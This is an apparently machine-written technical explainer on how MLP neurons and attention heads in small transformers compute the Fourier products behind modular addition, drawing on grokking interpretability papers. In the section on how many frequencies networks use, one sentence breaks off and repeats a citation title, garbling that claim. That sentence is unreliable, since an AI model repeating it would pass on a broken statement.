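# How MLP neurons multiply Fourier terms in networks that learn modular addition

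## The algorithm and the products it needs

Modular addition adds two numbers, a and b, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces the task with a clock, where hours wrap around in the same way, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The inputs a and b run from 0 to p − 1, so p = 113 gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, few enough for a researcher to run a network on every one.

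Small neural networks learning modular addition memorise their training examples first and generalise only much later. Researchers began taking such networks apart to explain this delay, which they call grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the weights of several trained networks to work out how the networks do the addition. They claim that the networks turn each number into cosine and sine waves and add the numbers by trigonometry. One step requires multiplying waves together, but the neurons only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero, so it is not obvious how they produce a product.

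### The parts of the network

The mainline model, which Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail, is a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with a single layer. Its input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The model outputs the answer at the position of the equals sign.

The first part is the embedding, a table that holds 128 learned numbers for each possible input. Each input is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that number and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying it by the embedding matrix picks out one column. The model also adds a learned vector for each position.

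Attention then moves information from a and b to the equals sign. Each of its four heads gives every token a score and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors, which are a fixed linear transformation of the embedding's output. Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

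The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of the residual stream plus a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to it. Two more matrices then map the 512 results to the output. There is no nonlinear operation between these matrices, so Nanda and colleagues multiply them into a single 113 × 512 matrix, the neuron-logit map. Applying it to the neuron outputs gives one score, or logit, for each candidate answer c, and the model predicts the answer with the highest logit. The residual stream also feeds the output directly, bypassing the MLP, but removing this path left the model's accuracy unchanged. The model has no layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in transformers that would have added another nonlinear operation to account for.

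### Adding by rotation

Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The wave cos(wa) then has the same value at a and at a + p, so anything built from such waves wraps around at p without further effort. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Form the waves of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
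3. Score each candidate c by cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Add up these scores over a handful of frequencies.

The pair (cos(wa), sin(wa)) is a point on a circle at angle wa, and step 2 rotates it by a further angle wb. Edelman and colleagues write the same step as the multiplication of two complex numbers, and the real and imaginary parts of the result contain the four products above. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and list multiplication as the nonlinearity it requires.

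For example, if p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. Here cos(3w) ≈ −0.9010 and cos(5w) ≈ −0.2225, and their product is about 0.2005. The sines are about 0.4339 and −0.9749, and their product is about −0.4230. Subtracting the second product from the first gives cos(w(a+b)) ≈ 0.6235, which equals cos(w × 1). The answer 6 has the same cosine, so the sine is needed to tell them apart. It is about 0.7818, which matches 1, while the sine for 6 is about −0.7818. Step 3 then gives the candidates 0 to 6 scores of about 0.62, 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90 and −0.22, so 1 has the highest score.

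### Why one frequency is not enough

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores about 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer when p = 7. When p = 113, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, which leaves a gap of only about 0.0015. Changing the frequency k does not widen this gap because 113 is prime, so a different k only changes which wrong answers get which scores.

Adding frequencies helps because each one gives a different set of wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. The mainline model uses five, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two waves nearly cancel. An answer wrong by 16 is harder to rule out because it scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35. Frequency 52 brings its total down with a score of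 −0.65. (The paper gives −0.56, apparently a slip.) Of all possible errors, 16 has the highest total when the five waves are equally weighted, at 2.59 compared with 5 for the right answer.

In principle, a network could rely on a single frequency if it made that wave's amplitude large enough. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this because spreading the work over several waves incurs a smaller penalty. For the right answer to be 100 times as probable as the runner-up, their logits must differ by about 4.6. One wave would need an amplitude of roughly 3,000 to produce that difference, while five waves would need about 1.9 each.

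How many frequencies a network ends up with varies. Four further training runs of the mainline set-up, differing only in their random starting point, produced three or four key frequencies each, and across Nanda and colleagues' other successful models the number ran from two to nine. In a network with p = 31, where 15 frequencies exist, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the strongest *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026)

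 input frequencies, 6.7 of them on average, were enough to recover 95% of its accuracy on unseen pairs. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough for a reasonable gap. For p = 113, their condition works out to four frequencies for an even chance that every wrong answer trails by more than a tenth of the peak. They note that single-frequency solutions do exist, but networks rarely learn them.

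At the other extreme, a network can use every possible frequency. For p = 113, all 56 waves add up to 56 at the right answer and to exactly −0.5 at every wrong one. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found all 11 possible frequencies in a wide network trained with p = 23. They prove that the output of an idealised version of this network comes close to a function that is high at the right answer and equally low everywhere else, but with some smaller peaks at wrong answers.

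### Waves as a complete set of building blocks

Researchers can check claims like these by using the Fourier basis to measure how much of a given wave or product a neuron's activation contains. For one input a and an odd p, the basis consists of a constant and a cosine and sine for each frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2. These p functions are mutually orthogonal, and every function of a is a weighted sum of them.

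A neuron's activation depends on both inputs, a and b, so its values form a table with p² entries. Multiplying each Fourier basis function of a by each basis function of b gives p² functions of the pair, and any such table is exactly a weighted sum of these. For p = 113, they are one constant, 112 waves in a alone, 112 waves in b alone and 12,544 products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Even random noise can be written this way, so the sum would reveal structure in the neuron only if a few of the 12,769 weights accounted for nearly all of its activation.

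The algorithm uses only products whose two waves share a frequency, such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Call these product terms. Each one splits in two:

cos(wa)cos(wb) = ½cos(w(a+b)) + ½cos(w(a−b))

The first half is the sum term, which the answer depends on. The second is the difference term, which is irrelevant to the answer and must be cancelled. Step 2 does this by subtracting sin(wa)sin(wb), which contains the same difference term. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), the functions that depend only on a + b, with their average removed, form a subspace of just p − 1 dimensions. Averaging an activation over all pairs with the same sum isolates the part in that subspace.

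The usual measure of fit is the fraction of variance explained. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the formula's total squared error over all inputs to the quantity's total squared deviation from its mean. A perfect formula gets 100%, and one that does no better than predicting the mean gets 0%. Fitting a product term with its sum term alone gets exactly 50%, because the product's two halves are equally large and uncorrelated. A high figure means that the formula tracks the quantity closely on average, but later parts of the network may not depend on the part that fits.

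### Where a product could come from

Most of the algorithm is linear. The lookup in step 1 is a matrix multiplication, and since the inputs are one-hot, it can produce any function of a single number, including waves. In step 2, adding and subtracting the products is linear once they have been computed. In step 3, the factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for a given candidate c, so the neuron-logit map can store them as weights. Step 4 is a sum.

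Linear layers cannot compute the products. Stacking them does not help, because they collapse into a single linear layer, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows for two layers. From the two lookups, such a layer can build only functions of the form f(a) + g(b). In the Fourier basis, these functions are combinations of the constant and the 224 single-input waves, and they contain none of the 12,544 products.

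A network cannot compute modular addition by any algorithm if every logit has the form f_c(a) + g_c(b). For any fixed a, the right answer takes each value of c once as b varies, and the same holds for fixed b as a varies. The sum of the right answer's logit over all p² pairs therefore contains every f_c(a) and every g_c(b) exactly once. The same counting gives the same total for the answer that is one too high, so the right answer cannot have the higher logit on every pair.

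Pearce and colleagues show how a linear model comes close to performing modular addition and where it fails. If the numbers 0 to 66 are placed around a circle and the points for a and b are added as vectors, the sum lies along the line through the angle halfway between them. That angle depends on a + b, but the sum can point either way along the line. The pairs 0 + 1 and 30 + 38 both have the answer 1 modulo 67, but their vectors point in opposite directions, so a linear read-out that favours 1 for the first pair must disfavour it for the second. They fix the model by inserting a ReLU.

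The one-layer transformer has three nonlinear operations that could produce the products: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the multiplication of each attention weight by a value vector, and the ReLU. In the second, the weight can vary with b while the value varies with a, so the model can multiply a function of b by a function of a directly. Elhage and colleagues note that if the attention weights are frozen, a transformer made only of attention layers becomes linear in its tokens. Freezing them in the mainline model would likewise make everything up to the neurons' pre-activations linear.

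Nanda and colleagues assign step 2 to "the attention and MLP layers" jointly. Attention's role is easier to believe, since attention multiplies by construction. An MLP neuron that receives cos(wa) + cos(wb) can only set the sum to zero wherever it is negative.

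## How one ReLU or GELU neuron produces a product term

Squaring a sum produces a product, because (u+v)² = u² + v² + 2uv. If a neuron added cos(wa) and cos(wb) and squared the total, its output would contain 2cos(wa)cos(wb), plus terms that each depend on only one input. Neither ReLU nor GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many transformers use instead, squares its input, but both bend upwards near zero like a parabola, and this bend produces the product term. A short Taylor expansion shows this for GELU. ReLU needs a different argument because its bend is a sharp corner, where no Taylor expansion exists.

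### Smooth activations

GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Near zero, Φ(z) ≈ ½ + 0.399z, so GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + 0.399z². Putting z = u + v gives

GELU(u+v) ≈ ½(u+v) + 0.399(u² + v²) + 0.798uv

A GELU neuron that receives u + v therefore outputs about 0.8uv, mixed with terms in u alone and v alone.

Four neurons can remove the other terms. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give this multiplication gate for any smooth activation σ whose second derivative at zero is not zero:

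σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(−u+v) ≈ 4σ''(0)uv

The odd powers of u + v cancel in the first two terms, which leaves 2σ(0) + σ''(0)(u+v)². The last two terms similarly leave 2σ(0) + σ''(0)(u−v)², and subtracting them removes the constant and the u² and v² terms. If σ''(0) = 0, a bias can shift the neuron's input to a point where σ'' is nonzero.

The gate is accurate only for small inputs. With GELU and u = v = 0.1, dividing its output by 4σ''(0) gives 0.00993 instead of 0.01. With u = v = 1, it gives 0.60 instead of 1. Lin and colleagues reduce this error by multiplying the inputs by a small number λ and the output by 1/λ². An exact product would need infinitely large output weights, which training cannot reach, but they consider the approximation reasonably good once the inputs are scaled down about tenfold.

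They also prove that a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n variables, so two variables need four. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) proves a version for products of powers with exponents r₁, r₂, …, which need at least (r₁+1)(r₂+1)… neurons. These minimums apply to activations with a nonzero constant term σ(0), which has to cancel. GELU(0) is 0, so three GELU neurons are enough, because GELU(u+v) − GELU(u) − GELU(v) ≈ 0.8uv.

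Training evidence suggests that the second-order term matters for learning the task. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113. With σ(z) = z, the networks could hardly learn even their training examples. With tanh, they generalised very poorly, but with z² or ReLU they generalised well at a suitable weight decay. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of tanh to its expansion, z − z³/3 + …, which has no second-order term.

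That explanation concerns what networks learn in training, since tanh networks can represent products. Tanh is curved at nonzero inputs, so a neuron with a bias could use it to multiply. These networks have no separate biases, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's input weights for a has the same effect. Wang and colleagues also note that their argument does not cover ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

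### Why ReLU needs a different argument

For ReLU, the gate's first two terms add up to |u+v|, since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. The whole gate is then

|u+v| − |u−v| = 2·sign(uv)·min(|u|, |v|)

The gate's output has the same sign as the product but the wrong size. With u = 1, the gate returns 2 whether v is 2 or 5. Doubling both inputs doubles the output but quadruples the product. Shrinking the inputs does not fix this, because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) for any positive λ.

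ReLU can multiply bits exactly. Lin and colleagues observe that the sum of a set of bits determines their product, since the product is 1 only if every bit is 1. For two bits, the product is ReLU(u+v−1). The network's one-hot inputs are bits, but multiplying them this way and storing an answer for each pair would take 12,769 neurons, one per pair, and the mainline model has 512.

The Fourier algorithm requires something between these two cases. Its neurons only have to multiply waves, not arbitrary numbers, and their activations can contain other terms as long as later weights can isolate the product term.

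ReLU(z) equals z times a switch that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron receives 5cos(wa) + cos(wb). The first wave is so much larger than the second that a almost always determines whether the switch is 1 or 0. The neuron therefore passes cos(wb) on for about half the values of a and blocks it for the rest, which is roughly the same as multiplying cos(wb) by a square wave in a. The largest varying part of that square wave is proportional to cos(wa), so the output contains a product term of about 0.63cos(wa)cos(wb).

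When Nanda worked out the mainline model's algorithm in 2022, attention seemed the obvious way to multiply, and the use of ReLUs came as a surprise. Nanda justified it with a numerical approximation:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695cos(wa) + 0.695cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb)

The last term is the product. Nanda called the details of the multiplication highly convoluted and left them to the appendices of a notebook. In the main text of their paper, Nanda and colleagues fit polynomials of this form to the neurons' activations, but do not derive the polynomials from the ReLU.

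### The expansion with zero bias

The derivation is short if the neuron has no bias and gives both waves the same amplitude. Let x = wa + φ_a and y = wb + φ_b, where the neuron's input weights set the phases φ_a and φ_b, which shift the two waves horizontally. The neuron computes ReLU(cos x + cos y).

1. Turn the sum of waves into a product: cos x + cos y = 2cos((x+y)/2)cos((x−y)/2).
2. Split ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half: ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. The neuron's output becomes ½(cos x + cos y) + |cos((x+y)/2)|·|cos((x−y)/2)|.
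3. Replace each absolute value by its Fourier series: |cos θ| = 2/π + (4/(3π))cos 2θ − (4/(15π))cos 4θ + …
4. Multiply the two series. The constants give 4/π². Each constant times the other series' first wave gives (8/(3π²))(cos(x+y) + cos(x−y)), which equals (16/(3π²))cos x cos y.

The result is

ReLU(cos x + cos y) = 4/π² + ½(cos x + cos y) + (16/(3π²))cos x cos y + smaller terms

or about 0.405 + 0.5(cos x + cos y) + 0.540cos x cos y. Wang and colleagues use the same factorisation to prove that a wide enough ReLU network with randomly chosen phases can perform modular addition. The largest of the smaller terms are waves at twice the frequency, 0.090(cos 2x + cos 2y), and their product, −0.108cos 2x cos 2y.

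A single neuron tracks the product only roughly, as the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7 shows. The two cosines have a product of about 0.20, but both are negative, so a neuron with both phases at zero outputs 0. The three main terms of the formula give 0.405 − 0.562 + 0.108 ≈ −0.05, which is close to the neuron's output. The product term contributes 0.108, but the other two terms cancel it for this pair.

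Averaged over all angles, the variance of the neuron's output is ½ − 16/π⁴ ≈ 0.336. The linear terms account for 0.25 of this (about 74%), the product term for only 0.073 (about 22%), and smaller terms for the remaining 4%. Half of the product term's variance comes from the difference term, so the sum term, which the algorithm uses, accounts for only about 11% of the total. If the neuron squared the same input instead, the product term would account for 80% of the variance and the linear terms for none.

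The neuron-logit map can reduce the effect of this low share by combining neurons so that their unwanted terms cancel. The four-neuron gate does this for the linear terms. Although the gate fails to multiply arbitrary numbers, it approximates the product well when its inputs are cosines. If u = cos x and v = cos y, its output, 2·sign(uv)·min(|u|, |v|), is about 2.16 cos x cos y, and this product term accounts for 98% of the output's variance.

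*Interpreting modular addition in mlps* gives a more intuitive reading, treating the neuron as a detector that responds strongly when both waves are near their peaks. For those inputs, cos(wc + φ_a + φ_b) is high at the correct answer c. The post infers that the neuron should respond strongly whenever this quantity is high, but that does not follow. cos(x + y) is 1 both when the waves are at their peaks (x = y = 0) and when they are at their lowest points (x = y = π), since x + y is then a full turn. The neuron outputs 2 at the peaks and 0 at the lowest points.

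The neuron does act as a detector on average. Its mean output over all pairs with the same x + y is (2/π)|cos((x+y)/2)|, which falls from 0.64 when cos(x+y) is 1 to zero when cos(x+y) is −1.

He and colleagues give experimental evidence that the network relies on the absolute-value half of ReLU. In their network for addition modulo 23, which has no biases, they replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. With |z|, z² or z⁴, the network still got every answer right. With z or z³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing. Both z and z³ are odd, meaning that flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, so neither has an even part like the |z| in ReLU. The linear half of ReLU is also odd, and He and colleagues explain that it cancels across neurons whose phases are evenly spread.

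GELU splits in the same way, into z/2 and an even part, z(Φ(z) − ½). For waves of amplitude 1, it behaves much like ReLU. The product term in GELU(cos x + cos y) has a coefficient of about 0.53, well below the 0.8 from the Taylor expansion, because the input is often too large for the expansion to be accurate. The linear terms, product term and remainder account for about 75%, 21% and 4% of the variance. If the waves are ten times smaller, the Taylor formula becomes accurate, but the product term accounts for less than 1% of the variance, because it shrinks with the square of the amplitude while the linear terms shrink in proportion to it. With ReLU and zero bias, the shares are the same at every amplitude.

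### What a bias changes

A bias β shifts the point at which the neuron switches on. The table gives the results of the same calculation for ReLU(β + cos x + cos y).

| Bias β | Coefficient of cos x cos y | Linear terms' share of variance | Product term's share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | 42.4% | 28.1% | 29.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.43 | 59.5% | 29.1% | 11.4% |
| 0 | 0.54 | 74.5% | 21.7% | 3.8% |
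| 0.5 | 0.43 | 88.4% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 96.3% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The row for β = 0.5 is Nanda's example. Integration gives coefficients of 0.709, 0.695 and 0.426, so the 2022 approximation was correct to about two digits. But Nanda's choice of bias understates how well ReLU can multiply, because the product term is largest when the bias is zero. Its share of the variance is 22% there and 8% at a bias of 0.5.

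Reversing the sign of the bias leaves the product coefficient unchanged. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), the two neurons' outputs differ only by linear terms and a half-turn shift of both waves, neither of which changes the product term. A moderately negative bias therefore raises the product's share, since it keeps the same product term and reduces the linear terms. It also makes the remainder larger, and at β = −1 the remainder exceeds the product term.

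At β = 2 the pre-activation is never negative, so ReLU returns its input unchanged and the neuron multiplies nothing. The mainline model contains neurons like this. Besides the five clusters of neurons that correspond to its key frequencies, Nanda found a sixth cluster, tied to no particular frequency, whose neurons fire on every input. Nanda was not sure what they do for the network. They can pass on anything already in the residual stream, including products, but they cannot create new products. At the other extreme, a neuron with a bias of −2 or less never fires.

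Whatever the bias, a ReLU neuron that receives one wave in a and one wave in b gives the sum term and the difference term equal amplitudes. Replacing y by −y leaves cos x + cos y unchanged but swaps cos(x+y) with cos(x−y), so the two must have the same coefficient. At least one neuron in the mainline model does not fit this pattern. In Nanda's fit to neuron 0, which has frequency 42, the product terms combine, up to a common scale, into

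−24cos(w(a+b)) + 36sin(w(a+b)) + 14cos(w(a−b))

The sum term has an amplitude of about 43, three times that of the difference term. A ReLU acting on two plain waves cannot produce such an imbalance. The neuron's pre-activation probably already contained products, which only attention could have supplied in this network.

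## How much of the multiplication attention does

An attention head can put a product into a neuron's pre-activation because it multiplies each token's value vector by a weight that depends on both inputs.

### How a head multiplies

The mainline model's answer comes out at the equals sign, so only the weights used there matter. Nanda and colleagues found that the equals sign gives itself a weight of just 0.1% to 0.4% on average, and that removing this share does not affect performance. The weights on a and b therefore add up to almost exactly 1. Call them ½ + δ and ½ − δ, and let v(a) and v(b) be what the head would write to the residual stream for each input at full weight. The head's output is then

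(½ + δ)v(a) + (½ − δ)v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + δ(v(a) − v(b))

The first part is a function of a plus a function of b, so any multiplication attention does is in the second part. The second part disappears if δ is always zero, as in constant-attention networks. In those networks, only the MLP can multiply.

In the mainline model, a token's score depends on that token and on the fixed equals sign, so each head's scores form a lookup table C with one entry per number. A softmax over two tokens is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so the weight on a is σ(C[a] − C[b]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If C is a cosine wave and the sigmoid is close to a straight line, then δ = α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) for some constant α.

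Suppose that one direction of the value vector carries the sine wave of the same frequency. The second part of the output is then

α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)) = −α sin(w(a+b)) + (α/2)(sin(2wa) + sin(2wb))

This contains a sum term with no difference term, which a ReLU neuron cannot produce from one plain wave in each input. If the value direction carries the cosine wave instead, the result is

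α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))² = α(cos²(wa) + cos²(wb)) − 2α cos(wa)cos(wb)

and here the difference term is as large as the sum term. In general, the difference term shrinks with the cosine of the phase gap between the attention wave and the value wave, and it vanishes only when they are a quarter turn apart.

The algorithm needs both sin(w(a+b)) and cos(w(a+b)), but a head with a single phase can supply only one of them without an added term that depends on a−b. So even at the head's own frequency, the ReLU layer must either supply the other wave or remove the a−b term from it, unless a second head has the same frequency and a different phase.

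### The four heads of the mainline model

Nanda and colleagues fitted each head's attention weight on a with the formula 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)), which has a single wave in each input with an adjustable phase.

| Head | Variance explained | Frequency k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 98.5% | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
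| 3 | 97.9% | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 |

The lookup tables behind these weights are nearly pure waves too. A single frequency explains about 99% of the variance of the tables for heads 0 and 2, 95% for head 1 and 92% for head 3.

A straight line fits the sigmoid well, explaining 97.5% of the variance. This is a little surprising, because the score differences run from roughly −5 to 5 and a sigmoid is almost flat at both ends of that range. The line fits partly because extreme differences are uncommon. The difference between two equal waves, for example, is less than half its maximum for about 63% of input pairs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the best-fitting line, the model improved slightly. Its test loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the right answers on unseen pairs, fell from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

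The model therefore does not need the curvature of the softmax. That curvature could not have put the sum term into the weights, because swapping a and b reverses the sign of δ but leaves cos(w(a+b)) unchanged. The product has to come from multiplying the weight by the value. The replacement keeps this multiplication, so the improved loss is no evidence about whether the model relies on it.

In heads 0 and 2, the values consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same frequency as the head's weights. This meets the conditions for the expansions above, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that the two heads compute products at frequencies 35 and 52. In the fitted coefficients, the sum term has an amplitude of about 0.29, compared with 0.5 for each plain wave. A zero-bias ReLU neuron that receives two equal waves produces almost the same mixture, with amplitudes of 0.27 for the sum term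 and 0.5 for each plain wave.

Nanda and colleagues interpret heads 1 and 3 differently. The two heads' attention weights are nearly opposite, so when head 1 gives weight ½ + δ to a, head 3 gives it about ½ − δ. If both heads have the same values, their outputs add up to v(a) + v(b) and the products cancel. The values contain waves at all five key frequencies, so the pair would only make those waves larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and the network uses two heads to compensate.

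The cancellation may not be complete. The evidence that the two heads have the same values is a plot of how large each wave is in them, but waves of equal size can still point in different directions in the residual stream. Where the directions differ, a product at frequency 42 remains.

Weight decay also counts against full cancellation. If the opposite patterns had no net effect, two heads with constant attention weights of ½ would give the same output with smaller parameters. With the paper's settings, weight decay shrinks every parameter by 0.1% per step, so parameters that didn't help reduce the loss should have nearly vanished within the 40,000 steps of training. Neuron 0, which has frequency 42, also has a sum term three times as large as its difference term. That imbalance is hard to explain if heads 1 and 3 send it only plain waves. The heads may well amplify the waves and also do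 a little multiplication.

### The frequencies without a head

No head has attention weights that vary at frequency 14 or 41. Heads 1 and 3 carry waves of those frequencies in their values, but their attention weights vary at frequency 42. Multiplying the two gives products such as a frequency-42 wave in a times a frequency-14 wave in b, and these contain nothing that depends only on a + b. By elimination, the product terms at 14 and 41 must arise in the ReLU layer. Nanda and colleagues neither draw nor test this inference from the head measurements. If the products of heads 1 and 3 cancel, then by the same reasoning the product terms at 42 must also arise in the ReLU layer.

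A frequency with no attention head is not necessarily weak. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' outputs onto the directions that the neuron-logit map reads, the sum terms had amplitudes of about 44 at frequency 14 and 45 at frequency 41, neither of which has a head. The amplitude was about 42 at frequency 35, which has head 0 to itself, and 63 to 68 at frequencies 42 and 52. ReLU neurons can evidently supply products about as large as those at a frequency where attention helps.

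At frequencies 35 and 52, the contributions of attention and the neurons to the multiplication are hard to separate. The path around the MLP is unimportant in this model, so products made by attention have to go through the neurons to affect the answer. The linear half of ReLU passes on half of any product already in the pre-activation, while the absolute-value half creates new products from the plain waves. A single neuron's output can therefore contain both kinds of product at the same frequency.

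### Which layer gets the credit

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) first described the mainline model's algorithm in the post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. They attribute the multiplication to both the attention patterns and the ReLUs. They list some competition between the two during training as a loose thread, but neither measure nor explain it. They also report that a two-layer MLP with 256 neurons and no attention learned the same algorithm, with a cluster of three to seven neurons for every frequency, so attention is not necessary for the task.

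Later papers tended to attribute the multiplication to attention. Zhong and colleagues call attention's ability to multiply crucial to the Clock algorithm. McCracken and colleagues, summarising the 2023 paper, write that the nonlinear operation "was attributed to the attention mechanism", and they describe a clock network as one that has the waves of a + b as soon as attention finishes. This is a stronger claim than Nanda and colleagues made. They attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together, and looked for the waves of a + b in the outputs of the neurons, after both layers had acted.

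McCracken and colleagues' own measurements suggest that attention does not finish the multiplication. They trained transformers with one to four layers, including some with learnable attention, and found that a wave in a plus a wave in b fit the first-layer pre-activations very well. Waves in a + b appeared only in later layers. If attention had already finished the multiplication, the first layer of neurons would have received those waves directly.

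A good fit of this kind still leaves room for small products. For comparison, a neuron in the mainline model that read only one direction of head 0's output would get between 70% and 79% of its variance from plain waves, depending on the direction. Most real neurons probably get a larger share, since heads 1 and 3 add more plain waves. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) also compares hundreds of circuits and concludes that networks with uniform attention and networks with trainable attention implement the same algorithm. Uniform attention cannot multiply, so this also suggests that attention plays a modest role, although two networks could reach equivalent representations in different ways.

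Stephen Welch reached the opposite view while preparing Welch Labs' educational video *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025). In the technical notes, Welch reports strong product terms and more evidence for attention as their source than for the ReLUs, but the notes include no measurements for the comparison. The network Welch describes uses frequency 4, which is not one of the mainline model's key frequencies, so it probably came from a different training run. The split between attention and the ReLUs could easily vary between runs, particularly if the two compete during training. If it does, both Welch and McCracken et al. could be right about their own networks.

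The ablations of the mainline model's attention layer do not show how much of the multiplication attention does. Setting the heads' output to zero raises the loss to 24.3, compared with 4.7 for giving all 113 answers equal probability. But this removes the plain waves along with the products, because a and b can reach the equals sign only through attention. Removing the path around attention also raises the loss, to 19.1, even though that path carries only a constant vector at the equals sign. A more informative test would hold every head's attention weights at ½, which removes δ but keeps the plain waves, and then measure how much of each product term remains in the neurons' outputs.

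Some recent work does not separate attention's share of the multiplication from the MLP's. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of a transformer that learns modular multiplication, states that the attention and MLP layers "together approximately implement" the two angle-addition formulas.

The roles of attention and the MLP are clearer in transformers that must look up numbers before adding them. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a two-layer model looks up the values assigned to variables, and attention routes them to the model's only MLP, which adds them. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for adding three variables modulo 23. Attention copies the three values to one position, where the MLP receives their sum and must compute, for example, that 7 + 15 + 3 gives 2. With three inputs, the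 wave of the total expands into products of three waves. An attention head whose weights are nearly linear in the waves can multiply only two at a time, so even if that attention layer did some of the multiplication, the MLP would still have to multiply by the third wave.

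## What the first fits and ablations tested

The path around the MLP hardly matters in the mainline model, so the products must appear in the neurons' outputs, whichever layer does the multiplying. Most of the evidence that Nanda and colleagues published in 2023 therefore concerns those outputs. They fitted formulas to the outputs, worked out what the neuron-logit map uses from them, and then replaced or removed parts of them to see how the loss changed.

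### Fitting a formula to each neuron

Nanda and colleagues ran the mainline model on all 12,769 input pairs and fitted each neuron's outputs with waves at one of the five key frequencies. The formula, which they call a degree-2 polynomial, has nine terms: a constant, the four waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the fit at the best frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

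In the reading notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a researcher points out that the paper's published code lacks the part that produced this result. Balcells (2024) replicated the analysis on the same model in *Grokking Modular Addition* and provides code. Because the waves are orthogonal, the calculation needs no curve-fitting. Balcells writes a neuron's outputs in the Fourier basis, squares the coefficients, adds up the squares for each frequency, and divides the largest total by the sum of all the totals. The code leaves out products that mix two frequencies, so its percentages may be slightly too high, but Balcells also finds 433 neurons above 85%.

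These neurons form clusters of 44, 93, 145, 87 and 64 at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, respectively. Most are far above the threshold, and Balcells reports that between 93% and 100% of the variance in these clusters is explained. The other 79 neurons are the always-firing cluster. They also respond to the key frequencies, but no single frequency accounts for enough of their output to meet the threshold.

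These fits are very strong evidence about frequency. If a neuron's outputs were random, the eight non-constant terms would explain about 0.06% of their variance on average, so chance cannot account for 433 neurons with more than 85% explained. There is also no reason to expect this pattern from a network that had only memorised its training examples.

The fits are much weaker evidence of multiplication, because the formula includes the single-input waves, so a neuron can score highly without computing any products. The table gives the scores that some idealised neurons would get, calculated for waves of amplitude 1.

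| What the neuron computes | Variance explained by the nine terms | Part due to products |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU of a wave in a plus a wave in b, zero bias | 96.2% | 21.7% |
| The same, with a bias of −1 | 70.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, with a bias of 2 or more (always on) | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU of a wave in a only, with a bias of 0.2 | 90.1% | 0% |
| Square of a wave in a plus a wave in b | 80% | 80% |

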